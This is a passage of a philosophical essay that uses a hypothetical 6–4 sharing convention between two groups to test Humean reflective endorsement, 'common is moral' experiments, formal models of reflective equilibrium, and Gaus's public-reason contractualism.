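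This looks circular, because a clear conscience matters most to people who already care about honesty. Korsgaard thinks Hume can escape the circle. In Hume's theory, feelings are contagious, so a knave who imagines how others would see him will feel some of their disgust, whether or not he thinks they are right. That may hold for most people, but Hume allows that some people feel no revulsion at dishonesty. Dale Dorsey points out that such people are an especially awkward case for readings of Hume that tie a person's reasons to their desires.

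Korsgaard then describes a more likeable knave. A rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, his lawyer finds a valid later will, made without her help, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it. The lawyer has read the *Treatise*, so she knows that she would hate herself for doing this, and why: unjust acts tend to bring down the system of justice, and her feelings respond to that general tendency. But this act would stay secret, do the system no harm and pay for research. She now thinks her disapproval is poorly grounded, and would cure herself of it if she could. She may leave the will alone because she could not bear the guilt. Korsgaard still counts that as a failure, since the feeling stops the lawyer without giving her what she regards as a reason.

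Korsgaard concedes that this difficulty comes from Hume's particular view that moral feelings follow general rules. But she thinks the case also shows a limit of the test itself, because we can approve of a disposition in general without having settled why we should act on it when doing so causes harm or requires too great a sacrifice. Appealing to usefulness doesn't answer the lawyer's question, since she can also ask why usefulness should move her. Korsgaard therefore moves from Hume to Kant, concluding that people have to test each motive as it arises by asking whether they could will acting on it as a law.

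Gill defends the Humean with an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. An umpire who knows that a sport's rules exist to make it competitive will still make an accurate call that ruins a close match, even if a wrong call would have only good consequences. Gill thinks the lawyer is just as likely to do the right thing. He also recalls Hume's comparison of virtue and vice with colours. Someone who learns that colours depend on the mind may have to revise her theory of colour, but a painting she loved will almost certainly still look beautiful to her. In the same way, the lawyer may give up a theory about morality and remain sure that destroying the will is wrong.

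These replies mostly predict what the lawyer will do, while Korsgaard wanted to know whether the lawyer has a reason to do it. An umpire who bends his calls whenever he thinks it will improve the match has a different disposition from one who calls what he sees, and players who knew he did this would not want him. Clients likewise would not want a lawyer who destroys wills she thinks foolish. On reflection, people endorse a readiness to honour valid wills without recalculating each time, and someone who keeps looking for exceptions does not have that disposition.

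The knave will not be persuaded, because he only needs to look honest. A Humean may have to accept this. Dannenberg argues in *Everywhere Chimerical* that our central obligations come from the rules of important social practices, and that we follow these rules out of a felt reverence. On this view, our obligations lack the unconditional hold that Kant and many others expect of them.

Similarly, a yellow may be glad that people generally follow customs and still ask why she should follow the 6–4 convention. Once she stops trusting her guilt, she resembles the lawyer in that a feeling holds her back and she would get rid of it if she could. Yet this hardly seems a failure of reflection. The lawyer's plan works only if it stays secret and other people go on respecting wills, whereas the yellow has nothing to hide and would be pleased if every other yellow rejected the convention too.

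### How common behaviour comes to seem right

A yellow could also learn the whole history and still feel that 4 is about right for a yellow, because she has never seen a yellow get anything else. Several experiments suggest that custom can quickly affect people in this way.

Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* describes an experiment he ran with the economist Luigi Mittone at the universities of Exeter and Trento. Students sat at separate screens in anonymous groups of three, and each chose a red or a blue button. If all three chose the same colour, each earned 10 tokens, so groups soon settled on one colour. After nine rounds, one member of the group learned that the payoffs had changed. If she kept to the group's colour, everyone would get 200 tokens. If she switched, she would get 300 and the other two would get nothing. At three cents a token, switching would earn her an extra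 €3 and cost the two strangers €6 each. They would find out only after the game ended.

After the nine rounds, only 29% of the students switched to take the extra money, compared with 68% of students who faced the same choice without the earlier rounds. In a later experiment with four such temptations, people kept to the convention about as often in the last as in the first. In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) take their results to confirm an idea they trace to Hume, that conventions naturally tend to turn into norms.

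It is striking that nine rounds made so much difference, since nobody could have thought red the right colour in itself. But the convention may not explain the whole effect. The students had also built up a history with two particular people, and even a very short history can matter. Guala mentions a game with no convention to break, studied by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which 78% of people took all the money when they had to choose between taking it and sharing it equally. The figure fell to 44% when the other player had first turned down a chance to end the game and leave the chooser with nothing. Guala and Mittone did check whether people were reciprocating their partners' trust, by having a computer make the partners' moves, and found no difference, but even then the students had played together beforehand. The experiment also measured what people would give up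 to conform, which is not quite the same as whether they approved of the convention.

Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) asked about approval directly. In the nine experiments reported in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, the commonness of a behaviour consistently influenced how moral people thought it was, whether the behaviour was selfish or generous. Lindström told Karolinska Institutet (2017) that the effect could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

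*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people in all. In five of them, participants rated behaviours such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a colleague's lunch on a 100-point scale, then rated them again after reading that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing the same. Their moral ratings rose when the behaviour was common and fell when it was rare, and the rise was larger than the fall.

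The size of the effect varied considerably from study to study, and people revised their beliefs about what others consider moral more than their own moral judgments. They also shifted more on fairness and conventional behaviour than on harm, which makes the 6–4 convention harder to test because it is a rule about fair shares.

The pattern also seems to hold outside online experiments. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex. The more common people thought a behaviour was, the more justified they tended to find it. A survey cannot show which belief came first, and Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people infer what is right from what is common and also the reverse.

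Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that people judged a behaviour more moral the more common it was in their own group, and that its frequency in another group had a weaker effect. Under the 6–4 convention, each group has its own habit. If the finding carries over, greens will tend to think it right for greens to ask for 6, and yellows will tend to think it right for yellows to ask for 4.

*Inequality Aversion and the Common-is-Moral Heuristic shape Third-party Morality* reports that people's dislike of inequality also affects their moral judgments, separately from commonness, and that in simulations it helps groups move away from a selfish status quo. So a yellow may still object to a custom, even if its being common weakens the objection. People who know that commonness sways them may also be able to correct for it. Deutchman and colleagues recorded how people reacted to a percentage showing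 how common a behavior was. In the reflective-endorsement test, people would also have this effect explained to them and then be asked to judge again.

### When people come to want what they can get

Custom can change what people want as well as their moral judgments. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people come to want less because they cannot get more, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A yellow who stops wanting 5 units spares herself much frustration, and may sincerely say that she is content with 4.

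More information will not always undo this. One taste would correct the fox's mistake about the grapes, but a yellow may know exactly what a fifth unit would buy and no longer care about it. We could give her 5 units safely for a year and see whether she would willingly go back to 4, but many harmless preferences might not survive that trial either. Someone who moves to a small town and comes to like quiet evenings has also adapted to what is available, and few people would dismiss her contentment for that reason. To discount the yellow's approval but not the newcomer's contentment, we have to decide which adaptations are bad for people, and that judgment begins to look like the outside standard the test was supposed to avoid.

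The philosopher Bernard Williams, whose view Korsgaard presents as a modern relative of Hume's, would ask whether the social world that people's values create is a good place for human beings to live. He hopes psychology and the social sciences can help answer this. Korsgaard suggests signs that people are suffering from their society's values, such as girls wishing passionately that they had been born boys, or frequent suicides by people who feel worthless. She observes that people who reject the ideals of masculinity and femininity usually complain that these ideals stunt everyone's growth, not that they are false.

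Signs like these could expose a bad custom that people say they approve of. But a yellow who has adapted thoroughly may show no distress, and then we would need a theory of what a good life contains to overrule her. Williams's view suggests another remedy, which needs no such theory. He thinks people may lose confidence in their values when a real encounter with another culture forces them to reflect. Yellows who spent time in a society that divides things equally might learn more from the experience than from any account of how their own custom arose.

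### Asking greens and yellows about the 6–4 convention

Suppose both groups know the history, have seen equal division at work, and understand how their judgment of a custom is affected by how common it is. Whether they approve of the custom still depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a clash in which both sides get nothing, the custom leaves greens 6 units better off and yellows 4, so both have reason to approve. If the alternative is equal division, greens gain one unit from the custom and yellows lose one. A yellow may therefore endorse her own habit of asking for 4, because it is the best reply to greens who ask for 6, but reject the custom that has greens asking for 6.

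If one group's objection is enough to reject a custom, greens could reject equal division too, because they would lose a unit by it. Letting each group object out of self-interest could therefore leave them with no acceptable custom. Hume avoids this problem because he thinks moral approval is what we feel when we set our own interests aside and sympathize with those whom a person's character usually affects. From that point of view, a green cannot object to equal division merely because she would lose by it. She may even come to prefer it if a fifth unit does more for a yellow than a sixth does for a green, because equal division then produces more satisfaction from the same 10 units.

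Requiring people to be impartial as well as informed makes the test more demanding, and anyone who adds this requirement has to explain why impartiality should count. In Sharon Street's constructivism, for example, a person's reasons depend on the values they already hold, which may not include impartiality.

The two groups' answers also deserve different weight. Custom and self-interest both incline greens to approve of the 6–4 split, so a green's approval is weak evidence for it, but her rejection of it after learning the history is strong evidence against it. Yellows' answers are harder to interpret, because a yellow who rejects the custom may simply want more, and one who approves of it may have adapted to it.

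### Whether a chance origin should weaken approval

Americans could learn that they drive on the right by historical accident and approve of the rule as much as before. They never thought the right-hand side was better in itself, and the rule still keeps them from crashing. A chance origin should matter only to people whose approval depended on a different belief about how the rule arose, such as greens who thought they had earned their 6 units.

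Chance alone does not count against a rule. A fair lottery also gives people unequal shares by luck, and they accept the result. But people who enter a lottery usually agree to its terms beforehand, and any of them could win. A yellow born a century after the first meetings never agreed to the rule and never had a chance at the larger share.

Hume thought that the moral sense gains strength from its origin because sympathy is something to be proud of. A string of lucky bargains gives greens no reason for pride or shame, so they have to judge the custom by its effects. The history still matters to their approval, because if the groups were the same size and equally strong, the same process could just as easily have produced a 4–6 custom. A green who would have objected to that custom needs a reason to approve of this one besides the fact that she gets 6.

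### Why the test works better as a veto

The experiments on common behaviour give us a reason to trust the test more when a custom fails it than when a custom passes. People tend to think well of whatever those around them do. If people who grew up with a custom reject it despite this tendency, a critic can point to those people's considered judgment without appealing to any independent moral truth. Approval is weaker evidence, because the custom may have helped to produce it.

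For the same reason, the test can miss a custom that has thoroughly shaped people's views of what is fair. One yellow may approve of the 6–4 split because she has thought about it and doesn't much mind, while another may approve because she can no longer take the idea of an equal share seriously. Both know the facts, so asking them only about the custom won't tell them apart. It might help to ask whether their approval fits with their other beliefs about fair shares.

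## Bringing judgments and principles into reflective equilibrium

A yellow who approves of the 6–4 convention may also believe that people who do the same work should get the same share. To reach reflective equilibrium, she has to consider the two beliefs together and decide which to change.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea in the 1950s. As Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, he wanted to know how we can justify our logical inferences and the rules behind them. We usually defend an inference by pointing to a rule, and a rule by pointing to inferences we accept. Goodman thought this circle was harmless. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. Rawls later gave the idea its name and used it to defend his theory of justice.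 It is harder to apply to justice, because people agree far less about which shares are fair than about which inferences are valid.

### From first judgments to a stopping point

The procedure starts with the moral judgments a person already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls keeps only her considered judgments, meaning those she makes without hesitation when she is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. These can include general beliefs, such as "equal work deserves equal shares", and verdicts on particular cases.

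She then looks for principles that account for these judgments and that she can apply to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she can amend the principle or give up the judgment. Rawls treated some convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as provisional fixed points. According to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method after Rawls, she can stop when she no longer feels inclined to revise anything. A new argument can always lead her to start revising again.

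Reflective equilibrium starts from moral judgments, so nobody has to derive an "ought" from an "is". Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" and said it did not presuppose objective moral truths, so a conventionalist can adopt it without conceding anything to non-naturalism. Some philosophers who believe in such truths also use it to look for them.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. A green who did this might end up with a tidy statement of the customs she grew up with. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every principle that might plausibly fit her judgments, along with the arguments for and against each. She can also consider devices such as the original position, but should rely on them only if they fit her other beliefs. Rawls doubted that anyone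 could finish this task, and in practice he compared his own principles with a few familiar rivals.

*Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels 2010, first published in 1979) explains why narrow reflective equilibrium is not enough. Many philosophers thought of a moral theory as a set of judgments plus a set of principles that account for them. On that view, the judgments support the principles, but nothing supports the judgments unless we grant them special authority as "intuitions". Daniels adds background theories, such as theories of what a person is and what morality does in a society. These can give us a reason to prefer one set of principles to another that fits our judgments equally well. He compares this to how scientists tell a law from an accidental generalization by checking whether it fits the surrounding theory.

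A background theory adds support only if it has some support of its own. Suppose a green defends the 6–4 split with the theory that greens have more ability, but believes this only because she thinks greens deserve 6. Her theory adds no support because it rests on the judgment she is using it to defend. Daniels excludes such reasoning by requiring that the judgments behind a background theory differ, at least to some degree, from those behind the principles. The history of chance meetings meets this requirement because the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's view of fair shares.

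### How the 6–4 convention could fall or survive

In one simulation by Axtell and his co-authors, people divided equally within their own group and unequally across groups. Suppose greens and yellows do the same. Two greens who have worked equally hard take 5 each, and if we ask them why, they say that equal work deserves equal shares. But when a green and a yellow have worked equally hard, the green takes 6.

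A supporter of the custom now has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. She may suggest that greens have more skill or greater needs, but suppose there is no evidence for this. That leaves only colour, which she already thinks is irrelevant to who should pay for a broken tool. She therefore gives up the 6–4 convention because it conflicts with a principle she already held, without anyone appealing to an outside standard.

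Another supporter might give up the principle and decide that equal work is irrelevant, and that people should get whatever share established custom leads everyone to expect. This accounts for 5–5 among greens and 6–4 between the groups, and also explains why the first driver to reach a crossroads may go first. She knows the split arose by chance, but so did the custom of driving on the right. Her beliefs fit together at least as well as the first supporter's.

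A critic can still ask whether she could accept a custom that gave yellows 1 unit, or one that required parents to bind their daughters' feet. If she can accept them, her equilibrium survives the challenge. Otherwise, she needs a limit on the authority of custom, and that limit may also rule out the 6–4 split.

### Scoring the possible end states

Descriptions of the method rarely say how to choose among different ways of making beliefs fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supply a rule that a computer can apply. A person has a set of judgments C, which may have changed from her initial judgments C₀, and a theory T, which is a set of principles. Her overall score is

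Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The three weights, written α, are zero or more and add up to 1. The other terms are:

- account (A), which is highest when the theory implies all of her judgments and nothing else;
- systematicity (S), which is higher when fewer principles imply more;
- faithfulness (F), which falls when she reverses or drops an initial judgment, but not when she adds a new one.

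Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is the degree of failure. For faithfulness, x is the number of initial judgments she has reversed or dropped, divided by the number of sentences under discussion. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. For account, x is calculated much as for faithfulness, except that an implication she has no view on counts as 0.3 of a failure.

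She first chooses the theory that scores highest with her current judgments, then the judgments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. The process must end, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

The paper's main example uses seven sentences labelled with letters and given no content. They fit the 6–4 convention well if two of them are the rival principles "shares should follow contribution" and "people should follow established custom", and if we take it as known that greens and yellows contribute equally. The other five are in the table.

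| Judgment | Contribution principle | Custom principle |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow may fairly ask for 5 | implies it | denies it |
| A green may fairly ask for 6 | denies it | implies it |
| Two greens who worked equally should take 5 each | implies it | implies it |
| Where there is no custom, whoever did more should get more | implies it | silent |
| Whoever reaches a crossroads first may go first | silent | implies it |

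Suppose someone starts by accepting all five judgments and neither principle. With Beisbart and colleagues' weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, two end states tie for the highest score. In one, she adopts the contribution principle, denies that a green may ask for 6 and no longer has a view about crossroads. Account and systematicity are both 1. She has reversed or dropped two initial judgments out of seven sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.92, and her total is about 0.992. In the other, which has the same total, she adopts the custom principle, denies that a yellow may ask for 5 and no longer has a view about rewarding extra work where there is no custom. Two theories tie at the first step and the computer picks one at random, so whether she ends up condemning the 6–4 convention depends on chance.

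A single initial judgment can break the tie. If she starts by denying that a green may ask for 6, the contribution principle wins. The example is symmetrical, so the custom principle wins if she instead starts by denying that a yellow may ask for 5.

The weights matter too. If faithfulness counts for enough, she keeps all five judgments, including the two that neither principle can reconcile. Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, which earlier discussions of the method had hardly considered. It is unclear who should set them. A green could protect the custom just by giving a lot of weight to staying close to her initial judgments.

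This is a model of narrow equilibrium, but it can include background theories if we hold them fixed. It also treats all judgments as equally firm, whereas most people would give up a view about crossroads sooner than a view about slavery.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same place

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) used the same model to simulate people with different starting points. Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and their logical connections, and gave two simulated people random starting judgments in each. He counted only full equilibria, in which the score is as high as possible and the theory implies all of the person's judgments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium.

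Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. In the rest, the same person could reach different full equilibria depending on how ties were broken. Among the 2,444 pairs of people who each had a single full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one.

The share of compatible pairs, meaning two people whose judgments could be combined without contradiction, rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. But some of this increase came from people removing contradictions among their own beliefs, since anyone who is inconsistent is automatically incompatible with everybody else. On a separate measure that counts differences sentence by sentence, people ended only slightly closer together than they began.

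Freivogel suggests that agreement grows because systematicity leaves people with fewer attractive theories. When he raised the weight of systematicity from 0.35 to 0.55 and lowered the weight of account, 57% of pairs ended up compatible, though more of them had been compatible at the start. If he is right, people converge partly because they all like simple theories. Their convergence would be evidence of moral insight only if simple moral theories were more likely to be correct.

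He also tested the complaint that the method can justify anything. In 30 of these networks, he tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting judgments. Typically, about 870 led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only about 22 different end states. So the method eliminates most combinations of beliefs. In every network, however, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. If one of the sentences were "The 6–4 split is fair", some starting points would lead people to accept it and others to deny it.

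Freivogel does not find this troubling, because his simulated people never meet, whereas real people who discover that they disagree have a reason to think again. But discussion may not lead real people to agree. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a whole community in which each member was guaranteed to reach equilibrium. They still found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

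### Why coherent prejudice is still prejudice

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that our most confident moral beliefs are the ones most worth believing. If they aren't, they could fit together perfectly and all be false. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone who judges, calmly and with nothing to gain, that we are morally required to kill people at random. Rawls's conditions do not exclude this judgment, and someone attached enough to it could adjust her other beliefs to fit.

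Peter Singer is suspicious of where our judgments come from. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors evolved a strong emotional response to killing at close quarters, while killing someone by moving a switch has been possible only for a century or two. He thinks that difference has no moral importance. The same suspicion applies to a sense of fair shares that people learned from custom, or inherited from foragers as Binmore proposes.

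Defenders can answer that wide equilibrium can include Singer's argument. His explanation is a background theory, and anyone who finds it convincing can give up the judgments it undermines. A green who learns that people tend to approve of whatever is common can likewise trust her approval of the 6–4 split less. But knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even professional philosophers' judgments changed with the order in which they read the cases.

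Singer calls a method that can absorb every criticism in this way "close to vacuous". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon concedes that the charge is largely correct, but says that anyone using the method still may not declare a class of judgments justified, or exclude one, in advance. He also denies that reaching equilibrium is enough to make a person justified. When a conscientious person reaches very different conclusions, we can retrace her reasoning, find where it diverged from ours, and ask who made the better choice.

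I think Scanlon's reply is the best available, though it answers Kelly and McGrath better than it answers the yellows. We could filter out prejudice beforehand only by using our own moral judgments, which need examining too. But suppose we trace the reasoning of the supporter who trusts custom and find that our views diverged when she gave up the principle of equal shares for equal work. We think she chose badly, and she thinks the same of us, though she accepts every fact we mention. With this method, we can identify exactly what we disagree about, but we need some other argument to settle it.

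### Codified custom and the filter on judgments

Narrow equilibrium comes close to writing down a group's conventions, since people learn many of their judgments from those conventions and then choose principles to match. Wide equilibrium can go further and criticise conventions, because customs often conflict. The equal split among greens exposed the unequal split between greens and yellows. The method may be weakest in societies that discriminate most thoroughly, since a critic would find far fewer conflicting customs to point to if greens were favoured in every area of life.

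It also matters whose judgments are included. Greens who consult only greens may never hear that a yellow finds the split insulting. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Interviews could bring in yellows' judgments too, though some yellows will have adapted to the custom.

Rawls's filter on judgments creates a further difficulty because it sets aside those made by people who stand to gain or lose. In this society that means everyone, since every green gains from the split and every yellow loses. Taken literally, the rule allows only outsiders to judge the custom, or insiders who can forget which group they belong to. The filter would also discard a yellow's faint doubt about whether 4 is enough, for lack of confidence. Joseph Raz objects that a lack of confidence is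 no reason to exclude a judgment at the start, since a weak one will probably be rejected during reflection anyway. David Lewis would let in every opinion, which seems safer here because a custom can make people hesitate over the judgments that count against it.

Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes considered judgments as those people make "under idealized circumstances and without errors". This idealization is mild if it only selects among judgments people have actually made. It is stronger if we ask what greens and yellows would judge with nothing at stake, and stronger still if we ask what they would believe after considering every relevant argument, which nobody has ever done. The more we rely on these hypothetical judgments, the less we can say that the standard comes from people's actual judgments.

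In a later critique, *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium*, Brandt (1990) compares the method with asking which moral system fully rational people would want in a society where they expected to spend their whole lives. This question is about what people would want, so they need not begin by trusting their moral judgments. But a green who expects to live her whole life as a green may still want the 6–4 convention.

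## Hypothetical agreement as a filter on existing rules

Even if the 6–4 convention fits everything a green believes and wants, that gives a yellow no reason to follow it. A hypothetical contract is a harder test because yellows and greens would both have to agree to the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, contract theorists hold that this agreement justifies the rule.

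The political philosopher Gerald Gaus used a contract of this kind to judge rules that a society already follows. The title of his essay *Why the Conventionalist Needs the Social Contract (and Vice Versa)* (2013) sums up his position. Conventionalists need a contract because a rule can coordinate people very well and still give those who lose by it no reason to respect it. Contract theorists need conventions because people who look for rules they can all accept will usually find several and disagree about which is best.

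### Why blame requires a rule the other person could accept

Suppose a yellow asks for 5, the green she meets asks for 6, and both leave with nothing. The green then tells her that she should have asked for 4. Lister's (2011) review of Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason* explains that anyone who makes a moral demand treats another person's conduct as their own business. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, philosophers in this tradition start from the idea that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral authority. The green may be certain that the custom is right and the yellow just as certain that it is wrong, but certainty gives neither of them standing to direct the other.

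Gaus (2013), in *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, answers with an account of resentment that he takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. If the green resents the yellow for demanding 5, the green takes the demand as a sign of ill will or contempt. This makes sense only if the yellow could have seen that she ought to ask for 4 and asked for 5 anyway. If the yellow is a foreigner who has never heard of the custom, or has thought hard about it and honestly finds no reason to respect it, she has shown no ill will and the green's resentment is mistaken. People who want to hold one another responsible without making such mistakes therefore need rules that everyone subject to them could reason their way to accepting. Gaus uses the term "public justification" for showing that a rule meets this condition.

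Many theories treat public justification as a kind of permission, so that an act is wrong unless everyone could accept it. Critics can reasonably ask why acceptance should outweigh everything else that matters about the act. Gaus thinks he avoids this question because, whatever people are permitted to do, they *cannot* have a practice of blame that makes sense without rules that others could accept.

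The philosopher Elvio Baccarini objects that we resent the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, even though Goebbels's own values may not have counted against what he did. Gaus replies that Goebbels either believed he was doing wrong or could have worked it out, and that gross evil is harder to rationalize than philosophers tend to think. If Goebbels couldn't have worked it out, Gaus says, others could have locked him up but would have had no grounds for moral resentment.

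This reply depends on a fairly optimistic view of where good reasoning leads. The argument also seems to establish less than Gaus wants. If one yellow honestly can't see the point of a rule, the green could stop resenting her and go on blaming everybody else. Gaus can give her a veto over the rule only by adding that morality should be a practice they all share, in which each knows beforehand what the others will hold her to.

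### Why a good rule on paper is not enough

Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, models disagreement between people who think justice requires doing the right thing whether or not anybody else does. Alf and Betty each favour a different rule. In the Go Your Own Way Game, each cares most about personally following the rule they think correct. In the Reconciliation Game, each would rather share the other's rule than follow their own alone. The table gives Alf's ranking of each outcome, then Betty's.

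| Outcome | Go Your Own Way | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow Alf's rule | 1st, 4th | 1st, 2nd |
| Each follows their own rule | 2nd, 2nd | 3rd, 3rd |
| Each follows the other's rule | 3rd, 3rd | 4th, 4th |
| Both follow Betty's rule | 4th, 1st | 2nd, 1st |

In the only equilibrium of the Go Your Own Way Game, Alf and Betty each follow their own rule. Each then sees the other as a wrongdoer, and Gaus expects trouble, because people punished for something they don't think is wrong tend to punish back. The philosopher David Enoch, a critic of Gaus's theory, considers this kind of fighting over who is right an improvement on that theory. The Reconciliation Game has two equilibria, one for each rule they could share. Alf and Betty still disagree about which rule is better, but neither gains by abandoning a shared rule alone.

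Which game they are in depends on how much each values having just relations with the other and on how far apart the two rules are by each person's own lights. Gaus thinks most people value a shared rule a good deal, because he regards morality as a technology that humans developed for living together. A rule that nobody follows can't do that work. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, he compares it to a blueprint, which may be excellent but shelters no one. On his view, people in a society have a moral duty to do something only if:

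1. the society actually has a rule that requires it;
2. the rule has the general features of a moral rule, such as generality and publicity;
3. every member of the society could endorse the rule.

Giulia Bistagnino, another philosopher who wrote about the book, found this puzzling. If a rule is moral because it passes a test of acceptability, it shouldn't matter whether anyone follows it, and if it binds because people follow it, it is unclear what makes it moral. Gaus sees no puzzle, because he thinks a society's genuine moral rules are those of its existing rules that everybody could endorse. Different societies can therefore have different true moralities, and every society also has some rules that people wrongly consider moral.

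This view disadvantages people who live under a bad rule. If the 6–4 convention fails the third condition, a yellow has no duty to ask for only 4, but she also has no right to 5, since no rule gives her one. She can say that greens and yellows ought to develop a better rule, and Gaus allows her to call a society defective, or even unjust, for lacking one. He similarly understands human rights as calls to create rights that people do not yet have.

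Conventionalists can accept most of this without giving anything up. Gaus describes his view of morality as thoroughly naturalistic, but he insists in *The Egalitarian Species* (2015) that his theory doesn't depend on naturalism. He adds that religious people and believers in independent moral truths can endorse the same rules for their own reasons.

### How members of the public narrow the list

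Gaus tests whether everyone could endorse a rule by imagining what he calls Members of the Public. Each stands for a real person and reasons only from that person's relevant values and concerns, but deliberates well. The idealization is mild. Unlike the parties in Rawls's original position, Members of the Public know who they are. They may support a rule for different reasons, one on religious grounds and another because it is good for business, provided each can understand the other's reasons as reasons.

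As Lister sets out the procedure, the members propose rules for some area of life, compare them two at a time, and rank them. They also rank having no rule at all, in which case people do as they like and nobody has standing to complain. Gaus calls this blameless liberty. It is the default, so a rule needs a justification but having no rule does not. The members then strike out every rule that any of them ranks below blameless liberty, and the remaining rules make up the eligible set. Finally, they strike out any rule that all of them rank below some other rule on the list.

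Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether loud music should stop at 9 p.m., 10 p.m., 11 p.m. or 4 a.m. One gets up early, one has no strong views, and one plays the trumpet. The trumpeter would rather have no rule than stop at 9, so 9 is out. Everyone, even the trumpeter, prefers 11 to 4, so 4 is out too. The early riser wants 10 and the trumpeter wants 11, but each would prefer the other's choice to no rule, so the procedure can't settle which of the two they should adopt.

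Gaus rejects both voting and bargaining as general solutions because the members would also disagree about which of the many ways of voting or bargaining to use. In *The Demands of Impartiality and the Evolution of Morality* (2011), he concludes that impartial reflection can narrow the options, but that actual people have to settle the rest by dealing with one another. He even claims that only an evolved morality can be justified to everyone.

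### How nine people settle on one rule

Gaus illustrates this with a game in which nine players, A to I, choose between two acceptable rules, M1 and M2. Every player except E prefers one of the rules, and E tosses a coin. Each player values a rule more when more people follow it. At the start, A, B, C, D and E follow M2, and F, G, H and I follow M1. F scores 21 with M1 but would have scored 25 with M2, so F switches. G switches in the next round, and then H and I do too.

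We can reproduce F's two scores by multiplying F's rating of each rule by the number of *other* people following it. If F rates M1 at 7 and M2 at 5, staying with three others on M1 is worth 7 × 3 = 21, and joining five others on M2 is worth 5 × 5 = 25. The ratings for G, H and I in the table below are made up, but they produce the same sequence. Each pair of scores gives the value of staying with M1, followed by the value of switching.

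| Player | Rating of M1 | Rating of M2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7 | 5 | 21, 25 | already on M2 | already on M2 |
| G | 8 | 4 | 24, 20 | 16, 24 | already on M2 |
| H | 10 | 3 | 30, 15 | 20, 18 | 10, 21 |
| I | 10 | 2 | 30, 10 | 20, 12 | 10, 14 |

In the first round, only F gains by switching from M1 to M2. G then has two companions instead of three, and M2 has six followers instead of five, which is enough to make G switch. That leaves only H and I following M1, and both then switch too. Nobody has persuaded them that M2 is better, and all four still rate M1 above it.

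If E's coin had fallen the other way, five people would have started on M1 and four on M2. The same process would have run in reverse, and everyone would have ended on M1.

The model assumes that people want to share a moral rule and will follow it once they share it. Gaus doesn't think self-interest alone can explain this, which puts him closer to Seabright than to Binmore. He argues that groups can sustain cooperation if their members follow rules unconditionally and punish those who don't, whereas cheats can easily exploit members who follow rules but never punish. Costa questions the experimental evidence that humans evolved to behave like this. If they did not, the coordination game would still apply to people who value a shared rule, but we would have less reason to think that most people do.

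### What endorsement shows when a coin chose the rule

Once all nine follow M2, each has good reason to keep following it. Each also prefers it to having no rule, since both rules were in the eligible set. Gaus thinks this is enough to give M2 moral authority. The process that selected M2 needs no more justification than the chance events that led people to drive on the right.

But the nine would have endorsed M1 just as firmly if the coin had landed differently, so their endorsement can't show that M2 is better than M1, or even as good. It shows that they can all live with M2 and that, now they have it, any one of them would be making a mistake to abandon it while the others keep it. That is quite a lot to know about a rule for driving, but it is less satisfying when much depends on which rule they end up with. With the ratings in the table, player I ends with 2 × 8 = 16 under M2 and would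 have had 80 under M1.

Player I also scored 30 at the start, when the group was split. H has fallen from 30 to 24. These figures depend on the made-up ratings, but the same thing can happen with other ratings. Even if everyone prefers a common rule to having none, some can still lose when the whole group adopts one.

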